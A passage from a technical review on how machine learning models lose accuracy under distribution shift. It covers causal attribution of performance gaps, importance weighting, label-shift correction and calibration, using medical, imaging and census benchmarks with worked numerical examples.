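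Both methods resolve this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It averages each mechanism's contribution over all possible orders. Here the dust's contribution is (38 + 32) / 2 = 35 points and the rarer disease's is (0 + 6) / 2 = 3. The contributions always add up to the total, and a mechanism that hasn't changed contributes zero. But the average is a convention for dividing up an interaction, and it can differ from the effect of reversing one change. Restoring the old disease rate in the dusty town would reduce the error by 6 points, not 3.

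Which kind of shift one finds depends on the causal graph. If the graph for the quarry town has an arrow from disease to cough, the cough mechanism accounts for all 32 points. If the arrow is reversed, the frequency of coughing accounts for 14.8 points and the chance of illness given a cough for 17.2, even though the records are the same. Zhang and colleagues describe a linear model whose loss rises by the same amount whether X causes Y or Y causes X, though a different mechanism is responsible in each case. They add that data alone generally cannot determine the causal direction, so someone has to supply it.

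Budhathoki and colleagues applied their method to the 1994 US census, with men and women as the two environments. In their graph, education affects occupation and both affect income. They found that the difference in income came mainly from the mechanism for occupation, meaning that men and women with the same level of education had different jobs. The other two mechanisms contributed almost nothing. The finding depends on what the graph leaves out, including a dozen other recorded attributes and each person's field of study, which was not recorded. The researchers suggest that field of study matters. If it does, part of the difference attributed to the occupation mechanism is a difference in what men and women studied.

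Zhang and colleagues removed many older patients from a training set drawn from four hospitals in the Midwest, trained a model on it to predict deaths in intensive care, and tested the model on 250 patients from four hospitals in the South. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 29.5% of this rise to the age distribution. Adding older patients to the training data reduced the loss of performance by 36.6%. This is encouraging because the method detected a change that the researchers had introduced and led to a remedy that worked. The experiment does not test how the method explained the other 70% of the rise, because nobody knows the right answer for that part.

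They also assume that every variable in the graph is recorded. In the drug trial, a graph without the strain would assign all 48 points to the mechanism for recovery. Doctors might then look for a fault in the drug or its use, although only the mix of strains has changed.

*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. When the model moved to a different annotator, differences in how annotators draw outlines accounted for a loss of 7.4 percentage points on a measure of overlap, and differences in how scanners produce images accounted for 1.6. When it moved to a different hospital, annotation accounted for 2.6 points and scanning for 6.5. The researchers expected this pattern from the design, but the data came from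 only 53 patients, and the standard deviations, between 6 and 9 points, are as large as the effects or larger. The researchers say the method still needs to be tested on synthetic data where the true answer is known.

### Testing which mechanisms changed

A more modest aim is to find out which mechanisms changed without measuring how much each one matters. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, add the environment to the causal graph as a variable E. For each other variable V, they test whether

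P(V | direct causes of V, E = training) = P(V | direct causes of V, E = deployment).

To check whether the mechanism for a variable V differs between two environments, one can weight the records so that V's direct causes have the same distribution in both, then compare the averages of V. If the averages differ, either the mechanism for V has changed or something missing from the causal graph has.

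They used the tests on a system that identifies skin conditions from photographs. On American patients, its accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups. On patients in Colombia, the largest gap was 12.86 points. The tests found changes at every level: the Colombian patients were older, three of the 27 diagnostic categories differed in frequency among patients of the same age and sex, and the photographs differed even for the same diagnosis and kind of patient. A correction for covariate shift or label shift alone would have relied on an assumption that the data contradict.

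In a second case, a model that predicts long stays in intensive care was moved from general units to cardiac ones. The tests found changes in the patients' age, sex, other illnesses and treatments, but no significant change in laboratory results or length of stay once the earlier variables were taken into account. Schrouff and colleagues suspect that one unrecorded variable, the reason for admission, accounts for all these changes, but their tests could not check this. A non-significant result also does not show that a mechanism is stable, since the sample may be too small or the change may leave the average the same. The researchers recommend using the tests to find possible problems, not to certify that a relationship is safe to rely on.

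Several newer methods try to work without a full causal graph. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, search for a small set of inputs whose changed relation to the label could explain a loss of performance. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, test whether a covariate shift or a Y|X shift has caused a large loss of performance in any sizeable subgroup. They then test whether a shift involving only a few variables would be enough to explain that loss. Their method keeps a variable as a candidate unless the data rule it out, so a small dataset tends to leave many candidates.

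Some of the causes that such methods find are software faults rather than changes in the world. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of how companies run their models, notes that ordinary drift alarms seldom distinguish a parsing error from a seasonal change. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) extends the causal graph to include the data pipeline, so a failed job that fills a column with blanks counts as a changed mechanism.

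Singh and colleagues found a fault of this kind when they moved a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital from an academic hospital to one that mainly serves poorer patients. The model lost 6.1 percentage points of accuracy overall and 15.4 points in a subgroup containing 42% of the new hospital's patients. The number of earlier emergency visits was the leading candidate for explaining both types of shift. The researchers checked the extraction procedure and found that the two hospitals counted these visits differently. After they corrected the count, the test no longer detected a subgroup with a significant loss from covariate shift.

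## What is the evidence that changes in the inputs alone cause failures?

Under covariate shift, the chance of each label given the input stays the same, so it is not obvious why a model should do worse. A model that had learned P(Y | X) exactly would give the right probabilities in every environment. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, a set of statistics slides, gives a short proof. Let p\*(y | x) be the true probability and p(y | x) the model's, and let the loss be −log p(y | x). At input x, the model's expected loss exceeds that of the true probabilities by

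Σ_y p\*(y | x) log [p\*(y | x) / p(y | x)],

which is never negative. Because this holds at each input separately, no change in how often the inputs occur can make another model better than the true one.

Accuracy can still fall if the new cases are harder, as at the clinic, where no better rule based on coughing was possible. Training is at fault only when a better model was possible, and there are three main reasons why training may not produce it. The model may be too simple to fit P(Y | X) everywhere, so it fits best where the training data are densest. Training data may be scarce in the region where most deployment inputs fall. Or the new inputs may lie outside the training data, so predictions there depend on the type of model rather than on evidence.

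### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose that y = x² exactly, that the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the model must be a straight line. Least squares gives

slope = Cov(x, x²) / Var(x) = (1/12) / (1/12) = 1

intercept = (mean of y) − slope × (mean of x) = 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6.

The line x − 1/6 approximates y = x² well between 0 and 1, with a typical error of about 0.07, and a held-out test on inputs from that range would confirm this. At x = 2 the line predicts 1.83, but the true value is 4. The relationship between x and y is the same at x = 2 as it is between 0 and 1.

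A model that could represent parabolas would have fitted x² and predicted 4. But flexibility alone is not enough, because many curves match x² up to 1 and differ from it beyond that point, and no training example rules them out.

### Importance weighting

If the deployment inputs do occur in the training data, but too rarely, one can give them more weight. The expected loss in deployment is

R_Q(f) = Σ_x Q(x) Σ_y Q(y | x) ℓ(f(x), y)

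= Σ_x P(x) × [Q(x) / P(x)] × Σ_y P(y | x) ℓ(f(x), y)

= E_P[w(X) ℓ(f(X), Y)], where w(x) = Q(x) / P(x).

The second line replaces Q(y | x) with P(y | x), which is valid only under covariate shift. It also divides by P(x), so P(x) must be above zero for every input that occurs in deployment. Importance weighting therefore minimises the average of w(xᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) over the training examples. Shimodaira analysed this method in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*.

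At the clinic, the weights are 2.85 for people who cough and 0.35 for the others. In the original town, the cough rule was wrong for 80 people who coughed and 20 who did not. Weighting these errors gives 80 × 2.85 + 20 × 0.35 = 235 per 1,000, which matches the clinic's error rate of 23.5%. The weights predict this rate without any labels from the clinic, but they don't change the rule, because it was already the best one.

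When the model is a straight line, weighting changes the fit. Suppose that 90% of the training inputs lie between 0 and 1 and 10% between 1 and 2, and that deployment reverses these shares. With plenty of data, ordinary training gives the line 1.62x − 0.44, whose mean squared error is 0.063 in training and 0.260 in deployment. The correct weights are 1/9 for inputs below 1 and 9 for inputs above 1. Training with them gives the line 2.38x − 1.21 and lowers the deployment error to 0.063.

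This correction makes the data less informative. Of 1,000 training examples, the 100 above x = 1 now carry 90% of the total weight. If every example's loss has the same variance, the weighted average is only as precise as a plain average of

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 1,000² / (900 × 1/81 + 100 × 81) ≈ 123 examples.

If the shares were 99% and 1% instead, the effective sample would be about 10.

Practitioners also have to estimate the weights. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007), in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, call it "naive" to estimate the two input densities separately and use their ratio as the weight. Where P(x) is small, a slight error in it causes a large error in the ratio, so they estimate the ratio directly. The domain classifier from DISDE can also provide the weights. With equal numbers of training and deployment inputs, its ideal output π(x) gives the weight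 π(x) / (1 − π(x)).

### When weighting does not help

Weighting helps the straight line because a line can fit better above 1 only by fitting worse below it. There is no such trade-off when a model is well specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters gives the true P(Y | X). *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for such models and with enough data, no method improves on the worst-case deployment error of ordinary maximum likelihood (ERM with the loss −log p) by more than a constant factor. Shimodaira had shown earlier that, among weighted versions of maximum likelihood, the ordinary one, with equal weights, is best in very large samples.

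The shift still has a cost. In one of Ge and colleagues' examples, a linear regression has d inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1 in training. If the deployment means lie a distance a away and the variances stay the same, the extra error from having only n examples is proportional to

(a² + d) / n.

With ten inputs, one of which shifts by three standard deviations, this is 19/n instead of 10/n, so the model needs about twice as much training data to reach the same error. Weighting would only increase the amount needed. If the model is misspecified, however, ordinary maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong answer however much data there is, as it does with the straight line, whereas weighted maximum likelihood converges to the best answer available to the model.

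Ge and colleagues suggest that large modern models are expressive enough to count as roughly well specified. Their theorem still doesn't guarantee anything for neural networks, because it also assumes that the training data determine a single best setting of the parameters. They list this among the assumptions that future work should remove. D'Amour and colleagues showed why it matters by training 50 image classifiers that were equally accurate on ordinary photographs but differed in accuracy on pixelated ones.

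Large networks also respond to weighting differently from simple models. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected how many images the network classified as dogs early in training, but after enough training the effect disappeared for most of the weights they tried. The same happened with a language model that judged whether two sentences had the same meaning.

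Importance weighting has little effect here because a flexible network can fit every training example. Once it gives a correct label a probability of 99.99%, the loss on that example is 0.0001, and multiplying by 256 raises it only to 0.026. The network no longer has to accept errors on some examples to avoid errors on others. In simple cases, training approaches the max-margin classifier, which depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal theory of this effect.

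Stopping training early or adding L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, preserves some of the effect of weighting the examples. But the size of the correction then depends on the stopping time or the penalty, which are unrelated to the shift. Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples of one class did change the networks' predictions, so discarding data may work where weighting fails. They weighted examples by class rather than by input, so they did not test covariate shift directly, but the same argument should apply to it.

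### Hospitals, wheat fields and cell cultures

Researchers can create a nearly pure covariate shift by resampling census records by age, but natural shifts are rarely that pure. The WILDS benchmark includes three useful natural examples. For each, Koh and colleagues added some data from the new environments to the training set to check that those environments were not simply harder.

| Task | New environment | Old data only | Some new data added |
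|---|---|---|---|
| Find wheat heads in photographs | Fields in other countries | 49.6% | 63.3% |
| Detect tumour in tissue patches | Another hospital | 71.0% | 82.9% |
| Identify the genetic treatment of cells | New laboratory batches | 29.9% | 39.8% |

The wheat task is probably the closest to pure covariate shift. Varieties, lighting and growing conditions differ between countries, but what counts as a wheat head in a photograph doesn't depend on where it grew. The main doubt is whether annotators drew boxes the same way everywhere.

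The cell task has unusually reliable labels, because the experimenters chose which treatment each group of cells received. Nearly every treatment also appears in every batch, so the label frequencies hardly change between batches. But this is not a pure covariate shift. Koh and colleagues point out that either a richer growth medium or switching on certain genes can make cells multiply. Cells that look the same may therefore have received different treatments in different batches, which would change P(Y | X).

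The tumour task, Camelyon17, lies between these two. Each input is a 96-by-96-pixel patch, and the label records whether its central square contains any tumour that pathologists marked on the slide. The researchers balanced the data so that half of each hospital's patches show tumour, so P(Y) does not change between hospitals.

Laboratories stain tissue to make cells visible, and the colours vary between hospitals. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work on the same slides, which found that staining was the main difference between hospitals and that randomly altering the colours during training could close the accuracy gap on a similar task. This is good evidence that unfamiliar inputs caused much of the drop, because altering the colours adds variety to the inputs but no labels from the new hospital. CORAL, a more general method that makes the network's internal features statistically similar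 across the training hospitals, did not help. It averaged 59.5% accuracy at the new hospital, compared with 70.3% for ordinary training.

The size of the drop also depends on the hospital. Models averaged 84.9% at a fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. The researchers chose the fifth for testing because its patches looked the most distinctive. They used the fourth to decide when to stop training, which inflates the score there.

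It is unclear whether P(Y | X) is the same at every hospital. Both the patients and the stains differ, and a shade that indicates tumour under one stain might be normal under another. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (2026) says that nobody knows in advance whether the differences between these hospitals affect the labelling mechanism, but Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, describes the same shift as covariate shift alone.

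The images make this hard to settle. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) tested how well a simple classifier could identify the medical centre from the features that large pathology models compute for Camelyon patches. Its accuracy, averaged over the centres, was 95.7% for the model Virchow2 and 99.9% for UNI. As with the X-rays in the pneumonia study, two hospitals therefore have few similar images whose labels can be compared.

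### Current models on the hospital test

Koyun tested eight pretrained models on Camelyon17. For each one, Koyun kept the model fixed, trained a simple classifier on its features using patches from one hospital, and tested the classifier on patches from another. The five hospitals gave 20 ordered training-test pairs. The average AUC at the new hospital ranged from 0.885 for CLIP, a general image-text model, to 0.996 for Virchow2, a model trained on pathology slides.

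These results are much better than one might expect from the WILDS figure of 70.3%, but the two measures are not comparable. A model could have a high AUC at a new hospital and still make many errors because its threshold for classifying a patch as tumour is no longer appropriate.

Koyun also measured how reliable the predicted probabilities were. Using more labelled patches from the first hospital usually made the probabilities at the second more reliable, but it made them less reliable in 8 of the 20 pairs for CLIP and 2 of the 140 for the other seven models. These exceptions mostly occurred where the AUC was already low, which suggests that more data from the old environment helps only if the features carry over to the new one.

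Differences between hospitals can still cause errors in such models. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten pathology foundation models on the harder task of telling types of cancer apart. When the models made errors, they tended to confuse an image with images of other cancers from the same medical centre.

### Repeating ImageNet

A shift can reduce accuracy even when researchers try to avoid one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built ImageNetV2, a new test set of 10,000 images, by following the original procedure for the ImageNet photograph collection. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to select those that showed the intended object. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on ImageNetV2 than on the original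 test images. The best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

Random variation in a set of this size changes scores by only about one point either way. Later models lost slightly less than earlier ones, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that years of tuning on the old test images had inflated the scores. If it had, later models should have lost more.

The researchers then varied how they selected the images. For each image, they recorded its selection frequency, which is the share of workers who agreed that it showed the intended object. They built three test sets from the same pool and removed any incorrect images they noticed.

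| How the researchers chose images | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set's frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At random from images with at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The highest frequencies in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The choice of images alone therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points. This is strong evidence that a small change in the inputs can greatly affect accuracy, but it does not fully explain the original drop. The models did far worse on the matched set than on the old test set, even though the matched set had slightly higher selection frequencies (73% against 71%). Recht and colleagues' leading hypothesis is a difference in distribution, which they suspect came from small variations in how people judged the images.

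ImageNetV2 is not a pure covariate shift either. Workers judged each image together with a proposed label, so the selection depended on both, which matters when several labels fit. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that about 30% of the original test images show several objects that have an ImageNet label. A photograph of a monitor on a desk could enter the collection under either label, and how strictly workers judge desks and monitors affects which is more likely. P(Y | X) can therefore change even for the same photograph.

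Some of the labels are also wrong. Guo took the images that 66 classifiers all got wrong and compared their labels with the judgements of people who had relabelled them. The original test set had 1,892 such images out of 50,000, and 61% of them were mislabelled. ImageNetV2 had 726 out of 10,000, and 67% were mislabelled. Mislabelled images that every classifier got wrong therefore make up about 2.3% of the original set and 4.8% of the new one, a difference that could account for 2.5 points of the drop. This estimate is rough because different people relabelled the two sets and may have applied different standards.

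Most of the drop must have other causes, most likely harder images. Recht and colleagues trained models on part of the new test data, but this did not explain the drop. In Camelyon17, by contrast, a single slide from the new hospital made a large difference. This comparison is only suggestive, because the new images were few compared with ImageNet's training set. It is also unclear whether the new images are harder for people. In a parallel experiment on CIFAR-10's small photographs, models lost 3 to 15 points, but people did about equally well on the old and new images that the models found hardest.

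Models trained on larger image collections also struggle with the hardest images. Guo tested 36 other models, most of them trained on images with accompanying text, on the ImageNetV2 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had got wrong. Their average accuracy was only 23%. Wrong labels caused some of the errors, but the average was still only 45% on the 265 of these images whose labels Guo could verify. Images chosen in the same way from the original test set gave almost identical averages, 22% and 44%, so such images seem about equally hard in both sets.

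## What is the evidence that changes in how common each label is cause failures?

Label shift can make a test's positive results less reliable even when the test and the disease stay the same. Suppose a test, like the cough rule, is positive for 90% of ill people (its sensitivity) and negative for 90% of healthy people (its specificity). If half of 1,000 patients are ill, it gives 450 true positives and 50 false ones, so 90% of its positives are right. If only 5% are ill, as in the quiet year, it gives 45 true positives and 95 false ones, so only 32% of its positives are right.

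The positive predictive value is the share of positive predictions that are correct. Overall accuracy is 90% in both populations, so reporting only accuracy would hide the problem.

This error can change who gets treated. Suppose that missing an ill patient does ten times as much harm as treating a healthy one. Treatment is then worthwhile when the chance of illness is above 1 in 11, or 9.1%. In the first population, even a patient with a negative result has a 10% chance of being ill, so doctors should treat everyone. In the second, a negative result leaves a 0.6% chance, so they should treat only patients with positive results. Doctors who kept using the old probabilities in the second population would treat all 1,000 patients, 950 of them needlessly. With the right probabilities, they would treat 95 healthy people and miss five ill ones. If treating a healthy person counts as one unit of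 harm, this reduces the total from 950 to 145.

### Correcting the probabilities

If P(X | Y) stays the same, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each label y for an input x:

Q(y | x) ∝ P(x | y) × Q(y)

P(x | y) ∝ P(y | x) / P(y)

and therefore Q(y | x) ∝ P(y | x) × Q(y) / P(y).

The model's predictions can be corrected by multiplying each probability by the ratio of the label's new frequency to its old one, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. For a positive test, the multiplication gives 0.9 × 0.05/0.5 = 0.09 for illness and 0.1 × 0.95/0.5 = 0.19 for health, so the corrected chance of illness is 0.09/0.28, or 32%. Saerens and colleagues set out this correction in 2002. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) point out in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that it does not require retraining the model.

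With two labels, every patient's odds of illness change by the same factor, here 1/19, so the order of the patients and the AUC stay the same. But the best threshold moves, because a patient is now more likely to be ill than healthy only if the original model gave a probability of illness above 95%.

With three or more labels, even the ranking of cases by their probability of a given label can change. Suppose a model gives one patient a 50% chance of flu and a 50% chance of a cold, and another a 40% chance of flu and a 60% chance of an allergy. If colds become ten times as common relative to flu and allergies, the first patient's chance of flu falls to 0.5/5.5, or 9%, while the second patient's stays at 40%.

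### Estimating the new frequencies without labels

Medical records or surveys sometimes provide the new frequencies. If they don't, the model's own predictions can. When a share s of patients is ill, the test is positive for a share 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s). If 14% of results are positive, then

s = (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 5%.

This is the calculation that gave the share of strain B in the drug trial. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend it to any number of labels. If ŷ is the model's predicted label,

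Q(ŷ) = Σ_y P(ŷ | y) × Q(y).

Held-out training data give the values of P(ŷ | y), which form a table called the confusion matrix, and unlabelled deployment data give Q(ŷ). Solving the equations for Q(y) means inverting the matrix. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in 1966.

They give the example of a pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the model labels 5% of patients positive, and the researchers suspect that the true rate is even higher. To use invented error rates, if the model detects half of all cases and raises a false alarm for 0.05% of healthy patients, it labels about 0.1% of patients positive in August. The true rate in January is then (0.05 − 0.0005) / (0.5 − 0.0005), or 9.9%, about twice the 5% that the model labels positive.

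The method requires that P(X | Y) has not changed, that every label found in deployment also occurs in training, and that the confusion matrix has an inverse. The matrix has no inverse if, for example, the model responds identically to two labels. If the model barely distinguishes them, the estimate is imprecise. With 1,000 new patients, of whom 5% are ill, the estimate from the 90% test has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. For a test with 60% sensitivity and 60% specificity, the standard error is 7.8 points, which makes the estimate nearly useless.

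Saerens and colleagues proposed a different estimator, which uses predicted probabilities instead of predicted labels. It starts from the old frequencies, corrects every prediction, averages the corrected predictions to get new frequencies, and repeats. In the example, the estimated share of ill patients falls from 50% to 21%, 12% and 9%, and eventually settles at 5%. This is an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, and Alexandari and colleagues proved that it cannot get stuck at an inferior solution.

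*Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) notes that, with two labels, EM requires a condition slightly weaker than a fixed P(X | Y). For each input x, only the ratio P(x | ill) / P(x | healthy) has to stay fixed.

### Why calibration matters

EM and the correction both assume that the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that 70% of the patients given a 70% chance of illness are ill. Neural networks often give probabilities that are too extreme. Temperature scaling, a standard remedy, divides the log odds by a single number chosen on held-out data. It cannot correct for label shift, which adds a constant to the log odds.

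*Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) gives an example with children's chest X-rays. A temperature fitted on validation data reduced the average calibration error on the official test set only from 0.172 to 0.169, and increased the error in 9 of 26 runs. In *RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction*, 73.9% of the development cases were benign, compared with 52.2% of the test cases. Correcting for the new frequencies reduced the calibration error.

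Temperature scaling can also leave a model's average prediction different from the true label frequencies, even without any shift. Alexandari and colleagues found this on CIFAR-10 photographs and got better results by adding a separate constant for each label. They recommend using the model's average prediction on held-out training data as the old frequency P(y), rather than each label's actual share, because otherwise EM would estimate a shift where there is none.

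*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) supports this advice with text classifiers that had not been trained on the task. On two datasets, EM reduced every classifier's calibration error by 0.9 to 4.6 percentage points when it started from the label frequencies implied by the classifier's own predictions, but increased every classifier's error when it started from the true frequencies. The comparison was exploratory, but its results agree with the theory.

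A model's average predictions can be far from the real frequencies of the conditions it predicts. In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) tested EchoNext-Mini, a publicly released model that looks for heart disease in electrocardiograms. Among 45,878 patients at a Boston hospital, eleven conditions had frequencies between 0.6% and 22.4%, but the model's average predictions for them were all between 28% and 42%. It behaved roughly as if half of patients had each condition. The model made similar overestimates on the test data released with it, so the move to Boston was not the cause.

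Otabor and colleagues corrected the predictions using the label frequencies in the model's training data. On the released test data, the average gap between predicted and actual frequency fell from 25.1 percentage points to 1.4. In Boston it fell from about 27 points to about 2, without using any diagnoses from Boston, and the ranking of patients did not change. This is good evidence that the correction works, though here it compensated for a fault in the model more than for a difference between hospitals.

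### Tests that change only the label frequencies

Researchers can create a pure label shift by resampling a dataset according to its labels. Saerens and colleagues did this with three small medical datasets. They trained a neural network on equal numbers of positive and negative cases and tested it on data with 20% positives. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) reports the averages over 100 runs.

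| Dataset | Share of positives estimated by EM | Accuracy, no correction | Accuracy, EM | Accuracy, true frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.8% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78% |
| Breast | 18.0% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver | 24.6% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

The correction added eight or nine points for diabetes and liver disease but less than one for the breast data. The network was already over 90% accurate on the breast data, and when the inputs nearly determine the label, label frequencies have little effect on the prediction.

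Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind in medical imaging, described in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023). They trained networks on 30 tasks, including X-rays, brain scans and endoscopy images, and tested each on data where the most common label was between one and ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration generally worsened as the label frequencies moved further from those in the development data. Thresholds tuned on the development data did not carry over. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, differed from its development value by up to 0.46, while the AUC was stable.

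Godau and colleagues then recalibrated each model with a temperature and a constant for each label, weighting the calibration examples by Q(y)/P(y). On the 24 tasks with two labels, this lowered the error rate by an average of 25% compared with no recalibration. Calibration stayed good when they deliberately used slightly wrong values for the new frequencies. Few teams seem to recalibrate, however. Of 53 research works that had used the same datasets since 2020, only one explicitly mentioned it.

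*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to find early cancerous changes in images of the gullet from patients with Barrett's oesophagus. Doctors regularly examine people with this condition, which raises the risk of cancer, but few of them have such changes. Eleven teams submitted systems. The organisers set each system's threshold so that it found 90% of the abnormal images, then measured its positive predictive value, the share of flagged images that were abnormal. The best system's positive predictive value was 32% on the full test set, where 12% of images were abnormal. It fell to 3.5%, or about 28 false alarms for every real finding, when the organisers resampled the data to one abnormal image per 100 normal ones.

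Bayes' rule predicts almost exactly this drop. A predictive value of 32% on the full set implies that the system raised a false alarm for about 27% of normal images. With one abnormal image per 100 normal ones, that rate gives a predictive value of 3.3%. The system's AUC of 0.920 on the full set does not reveal this problem. The area under the precision-recall curve does change, and the highest value any team achieved fell from 0.822 on the full set to 0.532 after resampling. This area can therefore differ between two hospitals even if a model ranks cases equally well at both.

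The researchers held P(X | Y) fixed in these experiments, so the results show clearly what label shift does on its own, but not how often it occurs without other changes.

### When the cases change as well

A disease often looks different where it is rarer, for example because screening finds milder cases. If 5% of people in a screening programme are ill and the test from the start of this section detects only 60% of these milder cases, it is positive for 12.5% of people. The confusion-matrix method then estimates that (0.125 − 0.10)/0.80, or 3.1%, are ill. The corrected probability of illness after a negative result is 0.4%, but the true figure is 2.3%. Using the correct frequency of 5% raises the corrected probability only to 0.6%. The test also becomes worse at ranking ill people above healthy people, and its AUC falls from 0.90 to 0.75.

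Clinical researchers call this a spectrum effect. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) calculates how its system's predictive values would change with the frequency of cancer, but notes that the calculation leaves out spectrum effects and differences in how clinics acquire images. In the examples Jaspers and colleagues show from the gullet competition, every system found the clearly visible advanced lesions, but most struggled with the subtlest ones. EchoNext-Mini also detected severe thickening of the heart wall better than mild thickening.

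A fall in AUC suggests that more than the label frequencies has changed, at least with two labels. One team in the gullet competition had an average AUC of 0.946 in cross-validation on the training images, which came from two hospitals, but 0.771 on a separate development set, a drop that rarer disease alone could not have caused.

*Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets* (Lu, Li and Evans, 2025) tested the correction on real differences between populations. It used five datasets of patients with suspected dengue or other fevers from Vietnam, Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Malaysia. The share of patients who had dengue ranged from 16% to 61% across the datasets. The models predicted dengue from age, white blood cell count and platelet count. Correcting for the true frequency of dengue in the new dataset improved the predicted probabilities in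 20 of 28 pairs of training and test data, and made them no better or worse in the other eight.

No method estimated the frequency reliably across all the datasets. The confusion-matrix method did worst, and several of its estimates were below 0 or above 1. This can easily happen when P(X | Y) changes. If the test in the example raised false alarms for only 4% of healthy people in the new population, 8.3% of results would be positive and the formula would give −2%. The confusion-matrix method's median estimate was about 28% too high, compared with 20% for the method of Saerens and colleagues and 2% for a plain average of the uncorrected predictions.

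The plain average's success suggests that this was not pure label shift, which biases that average towards the training frequency. In the earlier example, it gave 21% instead of 5%. The studies also recruited different patients. The Vietnamese study took children who had been ill for less than 72 hours, while the Philippine one included adults and fevers of up to 21 days. Models trained only on children had much lower AUCs on datasets that included adults, and their AUCs rose when the test data was restricted to children. By contrast, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), a follow-up to the study of 30 imaging tasks, found that label frequencies could be estimated accurately from the data. The dengue results suggest that this may not hold when the patients themselves differ.

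In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) examined the combination on a larger scale. They took 14 collections of images, text and tables that already contained different environments, such as the hospitals in Camelyon17, and varied how common each label was in the deployment data. This gave 560 pairs of training and deployment data. The differences in P(X | Y) mostly came from the original collections, while the researchers created the changes in P(Y).

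In a comparison with ordinary training, popular methods that adapt a model using unlabelled deployment data often helped when label frequencies were similar in training and deployment, but nearly all of them did worse under severe label shift. DANN, for example, tries to make training and deployment representations indistinguishable. If it succeeds completely, a classifier that labels half of the training patients ill must also label half of the deployment patients ill. If only 5% of the deployment patients are ill, at least 45% of its answers for them are wrong.

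Garg and colleagues found that two simple steps recovered much of the lost accuracy. During training, they balanced the labels in the training data and used the model's predictions to balance the deployment data. After training, they estimated the new label frequencies and applied the correction of Saerens and colleagues. Under large label shifts, these steps often raised the adaptation methods' accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points, and they changed it by less than half a point when the frequencies had not shifted. The estimates were useful even though P(X | Y) had changed, although the theory behind them assumes it stays fixed. On the text datasets, however, ordinary training followed by the correction alone worked best overall.

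## What is the evidence that the link between inputs and labels changes?

Much of the evidence on how often P(Y | X) changes in tabular data comes from WhyShift, a benchmark of five datasets introduced in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Three of the datasets come from a US census survey, and the tasks are to predict whether a person earns over $50,000, has recently moved home or has public health insurance. The tasks for the other two are to predict whether a taxi ride will take more than 30 minutes and whether a traffic accident is severe. The environments are states, cities or years.

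The researchers compared 22 kinds of model, each with 200 settings. They then used DISDE to divide each loss of accuracy between changes in the inputs and changes in P(Y | X). For this step they used XGBoost, a method that adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

### Seven shifts compared

| Task | Training → deployment | Accuracy lost (points) | Share from P(Y given X) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
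| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moved home | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public insurance | New York State, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income (simulated) | Younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

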